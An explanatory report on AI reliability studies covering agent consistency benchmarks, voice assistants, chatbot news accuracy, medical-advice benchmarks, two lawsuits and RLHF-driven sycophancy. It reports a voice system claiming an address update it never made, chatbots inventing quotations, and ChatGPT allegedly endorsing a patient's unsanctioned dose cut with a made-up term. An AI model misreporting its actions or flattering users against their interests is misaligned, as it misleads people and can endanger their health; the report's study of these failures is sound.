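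Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They treat safety as a separate limit that an agent has to meet, because averaging it in could hide rare but severe harm. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that causes the most severe harm in one task out of a hundred would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If it scored 0.70 on each of the other dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its total from 0.70 to 0.77. The researchers count only broken rules and damage during ordinary work as safety violations. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and the study did not test for harmful advice.

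### Twenty attempts at each task

Five trials reveal little about a task that a model fails once in twenty attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 tasks 20 times with 18 models. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, covers customer service and internal support at five invented companies, with tasks such as changing a hotel booking or adding a driver to a car insurance policy. After each run, software compares the company's database with the correct result. Any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure.

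| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79.1%) | 241 (47.5%) | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91.1%) | 128 (25.2%) | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71.0%) | 231 (45.6%) | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (93.9%) | 68 (13.4%) | 408 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are close to real examples of products A and B. Their average success rates were less than a point apart. Kimi-K3 solved far more tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt for more than three times as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on consistency, just behind Claude Opus 5.

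The published pass^20 for Kimi-K3 is 17.60%, which is higher than the 13.4% of tasks it solved in all 20 runs. Li and colleagues calculated it by raising each task's success rate to the power 20, so a task with 19 successes still scores 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. They chose this method because the standard estimator gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes (here, 20), which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

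Some of the variation came from the test itself, because another language model played the customer and phrased its replies differently from run to run. In an audit, two AI judges flagged about 6% of its follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory statements, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked. The agents therefore did not face exactly the same conversation 20 times, though this doesn't make the results useless, since real customers also vary their wording and misstate facts.

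### Whether more capable models are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect, which matters because one could argue that reliability will follow once models are capable enough. They accept this argument for a perfect model, since a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent.

If a product's average success rate is a, its pass^5 can be anywhere between a⁵ and a. It is lowest when failures are spread evenly over all tasks, as with product B, and highest when the same tasks always fail, as with product A. At an average of 99%, pass^5 is between 95.1% and 99%, so a buyer can learn most of what they need to know from the average. At 60%, pass^5 can be between 7.8% and 60%. The leading models on Thinkingbox had averages in this middle range, where two models with the same average can differ greatly in consistency.

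The Princeton study also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways of solving a task, which makes them vary more between runs. The scoring may also contribute, because a model that succeeds only 10% of the time on average fails so often that it must score at least 0.64 on outcome consistency, while a model that succeeds half the time can score zero. The researchers suspected this effect on GAIA's hardest questions, where some models became more consistent as they became less accurate.

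Thinkingbox reports more encouraging results for the newest models, which the Princeton researchers did not test. Of the tasks GPT-5.2 solved at least once, it solved 10% in all 20 runs. The share was 64% for GPT-6 Astra, and it rose from 25% to 60% between versions 4.6 and 5 of Anthropic's Claude Opus. These shares depend less on how many tasks a model can solve at all, so greater capability alone doesn't explain the improvement. But progress was uneven. GPT-5.4 reached 28%, while the later GPT-5.6-sol reached only 19%. Kimi-K3 reached only 14%, although its average success was nearly the same as GPT-6 Astra's.

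The two studies also measure different things. The Princeton score falls when an agent takes a different route to the same result, or when the cost varies. A customer who only wants a booking changed may not care about either. More capable models can be much more reliable at making that change, but a higher score on single attempts doesn't establish that they are.

### Spoken and typed versions of the same tasks

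These benchmarks use typed conversations, although people talk to smart speakers aloud. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave 278 customer-service tasks from a typed benchmark to a simulated caller with a synthetic voice. In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks on a single attempt. Voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed between 31% and 51% when callers had clear American voices and there was no background noise, and between 26% and 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions.

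Speech does not account for the whole gap, because the typed and spoken tests used different models. GPT-5 could reason at length before it replied, while a voice system has to answer quickly enough to keep a conversation going. GPT-4.1, a text model that lacks this extended reasoning, completed 54% of the tasks, only three points more than the best voice system in clear audio. The need to answer quickly may therefore reduce task completion more than the need to understand speech does.

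The comparison between clear and difficult audio is better controlled, because the same voice systems faced the same tasks. On the retail tasks, accents lowered the success rate by ten percentage points on average. The xAI system fell from 48% to 30%, but Google's barely changed. The accents were synthetic, so the size of the effect for real speakers is uncertain. In the 91 failed calls the researchers examined, systems often got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller had spelled them out, which stopped the call at the identity check. One system said it had updated a customer's address when it had not made a tool call.

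In *DuplexWorld*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) ran each spoken scenario five times with five commercial voice systems. The best system succeeded in 49% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 succeeded in 43%, but its pass^3 was only 21%. In one group of tasks, which resembled everyday use, the system had to guide a pedestrian to an entrance, one street corner at a time, without seeing which way the person was facing. No system succeeded in more than 53% of attempts at these tasks, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 had a pass^3 of zero.

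Sound quality did not predict how well a system completed tasks. All five systems received similar automatic ratings for sound quality, but one of the two best-sounding systems completed 2.3 times as many tasks as the other. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic handled conversational turn-taking reasonably well but completed about 1% of its tasks. Bhosale and colleagues did not run typed versions, so their results can't show how much speech itself contributed to the failures.

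*Talk2Agent* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of speech. It takes 60 command-line tasks and 351 desktop tasks from existing typed benchmarks and uses recordings of people speaking the instructions. A voice interface turns each recording into text, and the same agent carries out the tasks, so researchers can compare interfaces without changing the agent. They would still need to repeat the runs, because the agent's own performance varies from run to run and affects the score.

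### From office tasks to products at home

None of these studies tested Alexa+, Gemini for Home or the ChatGPT app, so their percentages do not apply to those products. The leading models made about ten tool calls in an average Thinkingbox run, while setting a kitchen timer may need only one. Some home assistants also handle common commands without a language model. On the other hand, the simulated customers in Thinkingbox were patient and did not change their minds. The Princeton researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which they warn may make agents look more reliable than they are in use. Reliability is probably much higher for household commands than for insurance claims, but these tests did not measure the difference.

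Some benchmark tasks are also faulty. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A wrong answer key makes a good agent fail every time, which lowers its accuracy without making it look inconsistent. When they compared the full set with the 26 clean tasks, accuracy was clearly higher on the clean tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve. Impossible tasks also can't explain Kimi-K3's mixed results on 408 Thinkingbox tasks, because it solved each of them at least once.

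Unclear instructions might explain some of these failures. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their desktop tasks to spell out what the checking software required, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 61% to 67%. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from reasonable guesses at vague requests. This reflects better on the models, but it is less reassuring for people at home, who normally say things as vague as "turn that off".

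People at home can usually try again, which makes pass@k relevant to them. A second attempt would raise product B's success rate from 80% to 96% but would not help product A. Retrying also helped the desktop agents, and it helped more when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong, but that simulated user had access to the result of the check. In a separate analysis of failed Thinkingbox runs, 67% ended with a normal closing message after the agent had changed something in the database and the last tool had returned no error, so a customer reading the conversation might well have thought the job was done. If the owner of product B noticed only a third of its failures and retried those once, the success rate would be 0.8 + 0.2 × ⅓ × 0.8, or about 85%. Retrying also can't fix a missed alarm, because the user notices it too late.

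A company could also try to remove the randomness. Setting the temperature to zero is not enough, because small rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can still change which word comes next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed that source of variation, using three smaller models that they could run themselves. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. For all three, pass^3 was still lower than the average success rate, whereas the two would be equal for a fully consistent agent.

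Even a perfectly repeatable model can give a different result when its context changes, such as when someone rewords a request. Even cosmetic changes to the computer screen that had nothing to do with the task lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61% to 56%. Removing randomness would still make faults easier for engineers to reproduce.

Even with these objections, the gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding every time still applies to home assistants, because they use the same kind of model to choose their tool calls. A single score is still a poor guide to that gap. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had average scores one point apart, but one completed 163 more tasks every time than the other. The size of the gap for lamps, timers and reminders depends on the finished product, including the parts that don't use the model.

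## Wrong answers about health and news

A household eventually notices that a timer never rang, but someone who gets a wrong answer about a tariff or a rash may never find out. People mostly ask about things they don't already know, and few of them check the answers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reported that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Chatbots are also becoming an ordinary source of news. A survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that one in five Britons use AI to access news, according to Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026). The Reuters Institute's international survey found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

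### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot can answer from what the model learned from training data, which ends at a certain date, or from what the product retrieves after the user asks, such as web pages or a news feed. Most replies mix the two, and the reader can't tell which source each sentence came from.

A language model's likeliest continuation is usually true when the fact appears in thousands of training documents, but when the fact appears once or never, the model has learned only what such statements normally sound like and can still produce one. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, includes an example from a test by European broadcasters. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, explained why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it included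 a statement attributed to the city council that the BBC's journalists could not find in the cited source or anywhere else.

Models rarely admit ignorance because training and evaluation reward guessing, according to OpenAI research that the EBU cites. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so a model tuned to score well will guess. If the test deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would earn an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points, the same as "I don't know".

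Knowledge from training also goes out of date. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. Late that month, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each told at least one of the broadcasters that Francis was pope. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same reply. It probably took the date from the Wikipedia page it cited, and the claim that he was pope from years of training text that called him that.

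Retrieval is meant to fix this, but it introduces its own errors. The product has to turn the question into a search, choose among the results and put passages from them into the model's context. The model then has to represent those passages correctly. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 article. Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with jokes from a satirical segment on Radio France. Even when the source is good, the model can misreport it. Gemini cited a White House page for the claim that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

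A reply can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. It may give a rule about benefits without saying that the rule applies in England but not in Scotland, or accurately list the common causes of chest pain without advising the reader to call an ambulance. Readers are unlikely to notice these omissions because nothing in the reply looks wrong.

### Grounding in Alexa+

Amazon said at the launch of Alexa+ that it grounds the assistant's news answers in material from more than 200 outlets, including Reuters and the Associated Press. *From Demo to Production* (Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, 2026), a paper by Amazon engineers, describes grounding in more detail for a narrower task, finding films and television programmes on Fire TV and the Echo Show. It explains how the system handles a request.

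A small model first labels the parts of the request, such as a title, a person or a genre. Two searches then start at the same time. One matches the labels against fields in the catalogue, and the other looks for entries with a similar meaning. If the first finds a confident match, the customer sees it within about 300 milliseconds. If not, the second set of results is already available. Only harder requests, such as "movies for date-night", go to a large language model, which receives the retrieved entries in its context. The large model can reinterpret the request and rank the entries, but it never generates titles.

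This design rules out invented films, but it can still return the wrong one. A customer who asks for "Jurassic Park Rebirth" probably wants *Jurassic World Rebirth*, but a system that looks for an exact match can return a different real film without flagging the mistake. A search for "new Dean Potter documentary" fails even though it names a person, because Potter is the film's subject and the catalogue's fields list only the cast.

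Mehta and colleagues scored the results with a standard measure of search quality that gives more credit to relevant results near the top. If only one title is right, a system scores 1 for putting it first, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. With the second search as a fallback, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for titles that speech recognition had garbled, and from 0.58 to 0.65 for titles that customers had misremembered. The average for simple requests stayed at 0.83, although the engineers' standard for them was "near-perfect".

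A film catalogue is one of the easiest sources to ground a model in because it lists every acceptable answer, and no such list exists for news. A company can exclude satire and propaganda by licensing reputable newspapers, but the model must still identify when a newer article supersedes an older one and describe both accurately in its own words.

### How often assistants misreport the news

The BBC made the first large measurement in December 2024, when it put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Its journalists evaluated 362 answers and found significant issues in 51%. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in them. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*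 (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60% of its answers, and Perplexity did best, with just over 40%.

The BBC and the EBU then repeated the exercise with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising, which meant adding a slant that the cited source did not contain. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The EBU defines a significant issue as one that "could materially mislead the user".

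They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources. Accuracy followed at 20%, and missing context at 14%.

| Assistant (free version, mid-2025) | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
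|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind, not the share that were wrong. Much of it comes from problems with Gemini's links, and without Gemini it would be about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%, so Gemini's answers were about as accurate as the others' but much harder to check.

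The rates also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The toll had risen for weeks, and articles with every earlier figure were still online. A model that retrieves several of these articles has to identify the latest. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noted that assistants often blended articles from different dates into one account.

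The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions broadcasters had added on local matters. Some instead denied the true premise of a question. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

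The percentages warrant some caution. The broadcasters were grading the use of their own journalism, and they want AI companies to change how they use it. They also began each question by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. An assistant that found nothing suitable on the broadcaster's site may have cited an irrelevant page to comply, though that can't explain why three of the assistants gave the name of a dead pope.

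Only the BBC's own data allow a comparison over time. The share of answers in its data with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% of 237 answers in the second, a larger drop than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. The inaccuracy rate fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The BBC had also switched from mostly paid versions of the products to free ones and changed some of the questions, so the two rounds are not fully comparable.

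### News tests in 2026

The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures. Those figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then the default models in the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models. Two other groups tested chatbots more recently, with different methods.

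Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then rated repeated answers to 22 of them, from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable and accurate, and no chatbot repeated the misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But some gave old figures or policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, a serious omission for someone working out what they are entitled to. Asking daily also revealed changes that a single round of questions, like the EBU's, would have missed, including one case in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

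The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot identified the claim as false. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

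These results are better than the EBU's, but the task was probably easier in one respect. When journalists have already debunked a famous falsehood, a chatbot only has to find their articles and repeat the correction. Most questions about a changing death toll or a local benefit rule have no such article to find. The tests also used different standards, since a journalist could mark down an answer for a bad link even if it correctly rejected propaganda. Chatbots have very likely improved since mid-2025, especially at resisting false premises, but nobody has repeated the EBU's questions on current versions, so we don't know how much they have improved on ordinary news questions.

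### What NOHARM counts

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called NOHARM to measure how often a model's medical advice could seriously hurt a patient if somebody followed it exactly. It uses 100 cases in ten specialties, adapted from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, they listed possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each of the 4,249 actions, producing 12,747 ratings.

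The physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a good answer should include the action, and 3 or less meant that it should not. Errors were more severe the further the rating was from the middle, so leaving out an action rated 9 was a severe error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 was a severe error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so. Software built on language models then compared each system's written answer with the list, and agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

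The researchers focused on 20 general and medical models and four clinical search tools, which look up medical literature before they answer. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no reliable differences among the four. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

In one published example, a cancer patient wanted to continue treatment after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and involving specialists, and the grading software found no errors in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with precautions. Chatbots much more often fail by leaving out a necessary test, which is harder to notice than a dangerous recommendation like Gemini's.

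In about a quarter of these cases (24.6%), the answer contained or lacked something that three physicians thought could cause severe harm. This does not mean that a quarter of patients come to harm, or that a quarter of all health answers are dangerous. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to want a specialist's opinion, and a doctor who reads the answer may supply what is missing. The grading was also strict. An action that the answer implied but did not state often counted as an omission, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question.

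Other findings suggest that consumers could get worse answers than these rates indicate. Every model performed worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an unrelated item of medical history. The general models improved when the prompt asked for a complete answer, but people at home seldom ask for one, and a two-sentence spoken reply can hardly be complete. Several clinical products also scored lower when the researchers tested them by hand through the customer interface than when they were tested through a programming interface, although the tests took place on different dates.

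The available figures for patients' own questions are older. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on automated grading, cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that put 222 patient questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3. According to the paper, between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model. This range overlaps with the one for severe errors in advice to doctors, but the two measure different things.

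### From a capable model to a useful consultation

In NOHARM, the model receives a written case, but in a real consultation somebody has to gather the facts first. Microsoft tested a system that gathers them itself, MAI-DxO, in a study published in the journal Science on 22 October 2026. The system and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

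Results like these, and near-perfect scores in medical exams, have led health authorities to consider chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. Britain's National Health Service has written of a "new gateway to the healthcare system", according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when members of the public use chatbots this way.

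*LLM chatbots look smart in tests*, by Adlam, describes a trial involving 1,298 adults in the UK and ten scenarios designed by physicians. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would. When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance, in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%.

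The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information too (Nature Asia, 2026). Both problems can occur in one consultation. In an invented example, users mention the decisive symptom in 70% of conversations, the model is right in 95% of those, and users pick out the right advice and act on it 70% of the time. The consultation then works in 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 47% of cases. A model that was always right in those conversations would raise that only to 49%. A model that asked the right questions, so that the decisive symptom came up 95% of the time, would raise it to 63%.

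The main difference between the two studies is who decided what information the system received. Microsoft's system chose its own questions, which a simulated case can answer, while the Oxford participants decided what to type. They were also acting out an illness they didn't have, so they may have left out details that a person in pain would mention first. But someone who is frightened or confused may describe their symptoms less clearly than a volunteer with a written scenario.

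The Oxford trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024, so it can't show how people would do with the chatbots of late 2026. Newer models may ask more follow-up questions and give plainer advice. Wu and colleagues ran a trial with GPT-5.4 in April 2026, but its users were doctors. Each of the 101 US generalist physicians wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resource they liked.

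Doctors with access to AI wrote better plans than doctors without it, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used the chat window, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or GPT-5.4's. So even trained users lose much of what a capable model offers. The doctors could at least describe the case properly and recognise bad advice, which many patients can't do.

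### Two lawsuits over medical advice

On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. The suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and putting engagement and profit ahead of public safety, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

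Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died of a seizure. Her family sued on 27 October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her on reducing her prescribed medication. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) draws on the complaint and on reporting by The New York Times. In one exchange it quotes, ChatGPT approved of changing a dose without telling the doctor, called the practice common and gave it a clinical-sounding name. Several medical professionals told the newspaper that they had never heard the term.

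If the quotation is accurate, the chatbot invented a fact and agreed to something the user already wanted to do. By 2025 Wan and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week, so a test that asks one medical question in a fresh conversation would reveal little about what Wan saw. The allegation in the Winters case is closer to what NOHARM measures, because failing to send a patient for urgent care is a severe omission. Neither complaint establishes that the advice caused the injury. A court would have to consider what else each person knew and had been told, and what they would have done without the chatbot.

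OpenAI's reply to Winters describes ChatGPT's intended use, but people also use it in other ways. A disclaimer may affect who is legally responsible, but it does little to help a user who has just received a confident, specific answer to a medical question.

### People with no doctor to ask

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health can't easily see a doctor, so a fair assessment has to count the good it does them. Wu and colleagues make this argument by asking "compared with what?" To represent getting no advice, they included an imaginary adviser who always recommends doing nothing. Its advice had the potential for severe harm in 37% of NOHARM's cases, a higher rate than for any of the models.

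The comparison with doing nothing is less favourable to consumer chatbots than it looks. A doctor had already judged that each of these cases needed a specialist's opinion, so inaction was unusually dangerous. With a cold or a mild sprain, doing nothing special is often the right choice, and a chatbot can do more harm than good. Much of the advice that scored well in NOHARM was to order tests or prescribe drugs, which people can't do without a doctor. People without a chatbot also turn to other sources. The Oxford control group used their normal sources and did as well as the people with a language model.

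Still, the Oxford result comes from 2024 models, and the leading models of 2026 wrote better plans than generalist physicians did. For someone who lives hours from a clinic, a current chatbot that explains a test result or recognises an emergency could well be worth having, even if it is sometimes wrong. That benefit is largely unmeasured. To measure it, researchers would need to track the health of people without access to care, some with a current chatbot and some without.

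The argument also applies only to some users. Wan had a doctor, and used ChatGPT to help write messages asking for lower doses of another drug. Without the chatbot, she could still have gotten advice from a physician who knew her history.

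## Agreement with the user and harm that builds up over long conversations

In the exchange that Bowen Wan's family quotes, ChatGPT approved of something Wan already wanted to do. Such a reply is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Sycophancy can be as minor as confirming a sum that the user got wrong. A single agreeable reply rarely does much harm, but some people exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, and the model uses each reply as part of the input for the next one.

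### How training can reward agreement

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further on people's opinions of its replies. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two replies to the same prompt and a human rater chooses the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

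The reward model usually rests on the assumption that a rater's choice between replies A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = s(rA − rB), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here s is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, reply A agrees with it, and reply B politely corrects it. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the scores must differ by

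rA − rB = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

The company doesn't simply maximise the score, because the model could then drift into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. It subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model, multiplied by a penalty weight w. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the best possible solution to this problem. It multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(r/w) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The odds of A against B therefore become

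new odds = old odds × exp((rA − rB)/w)

If the original model was equally likely to agree with the mistake or correct it, and w is 0.1, the trained model's odds of agreeing are exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. It agrees about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the correction.

| Original chance of agreeing | After training, w = 1 | After training, w = 0.2 | After training, w = 0.1 |
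|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 88.4% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 45.8% | 86.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 36.8% |

If the model starts out equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, a penalty weight of 1 makes it agree exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. A lower weight exaggerates their preference. In the bottom row, the model almost always corrected the mistake before this training, and it is harder to shift. Shapira and colleagues expect the effect to nearly disappear when the original model gives the correct answer a high probability whatever the user believes.

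The figure of 58 to 1 depends on the strong assumptions that there are only two possible replies, that raters choose as the formula predicts, that the reward model has been trained on enough comparisons to match their preferences exactly, and that training reaches the theoretical optimum. Real training only approximates these conditions, and a company may also reward the model for following written rules or for giving answers that software can check.

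With more than two replies, whether training makes the model more or less agreeable can depend on how hard the company trains. In an invented example, nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth beats it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average score is slightly below the correction's, because 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 ≈ −0.09. Very light training would therefore make the model a little less agreeable. With w at 0.1, training would eliminate the tenth reply and favour the other nine, moving the odds of agreement from even to about 52 to 1.

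This matters only if raters prefer agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier study that found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. The study also found, in existing preference data, that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Raters may find such replies kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. In the second case, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would increase when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Their conjecture is relevant to any product that learns from its own users' approval, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

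### Measurements of the effect

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

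They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and more accurate on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

So training on preferences made agreement more likely on a large minority of these prompts and less likely on the rest. The questions were mostly trivia with known answers, and the reward models were not the private ones that companies use for ChatGPT or Gemini. Most of the evidence about those products comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model that August, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but gave no separate figure for sycophancy.

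### How earlier messages shape the next reply

When a conversation begins, the context contains little except the system prompt and the user's first message. After a few weeks it may contain hundreds of messages, about half of which the model wrote.

In an invented example, a user mentions that a neighbour's new aerial seems to point at their flat. The chatbot replies that this is a bit odd and might be worth keeping an eye on. The user returns with a list of dates and times, and the chatbot helps to sort them. By the fiftieth message, the conversation reads like the record of a joint investigation, and the most likely continuation is another finding. If the user had asked about the aerial in a new chat, the chatbot might have explained that aerials point at transmitters.

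Sycophancy worsens the harm that builds up over long conversations. Shapira and colleagues treat the prompt as including the conversation so far, so a user's position can build up over many messages even if no single message states it. A reward model that favours agreement then favours replies that agree with that position. Each of these replies also becomes part of the context, where it appears to support the position.

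Meanwhile, the company's instructions become a smaller part of the text. A system prompt of 500 words makes up about 0.5% of the context after 1,000 messages that average 100 words each. Length is only a rough guide to influence, but Amazon's engineers saw that later text had more influence on models, so the system prompt's position at the start may weaken it further. If the conversation exceeds the maximum length, the product has to drop or summarise older messages, and a warning sign from the first evening may be lost.

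Memory carries some of this into new conversations. It spares a vegetarian from mentioning their diet every time, but a saved note can also record a belief as a fact, such as "the user's neighbour is watching them". A new chat then starts from that belief, and the user loses an easy way to get a fresh opinion. A note can also help the user. For example, a note that someone stopped sleeping last week might lead to a more careful reply.

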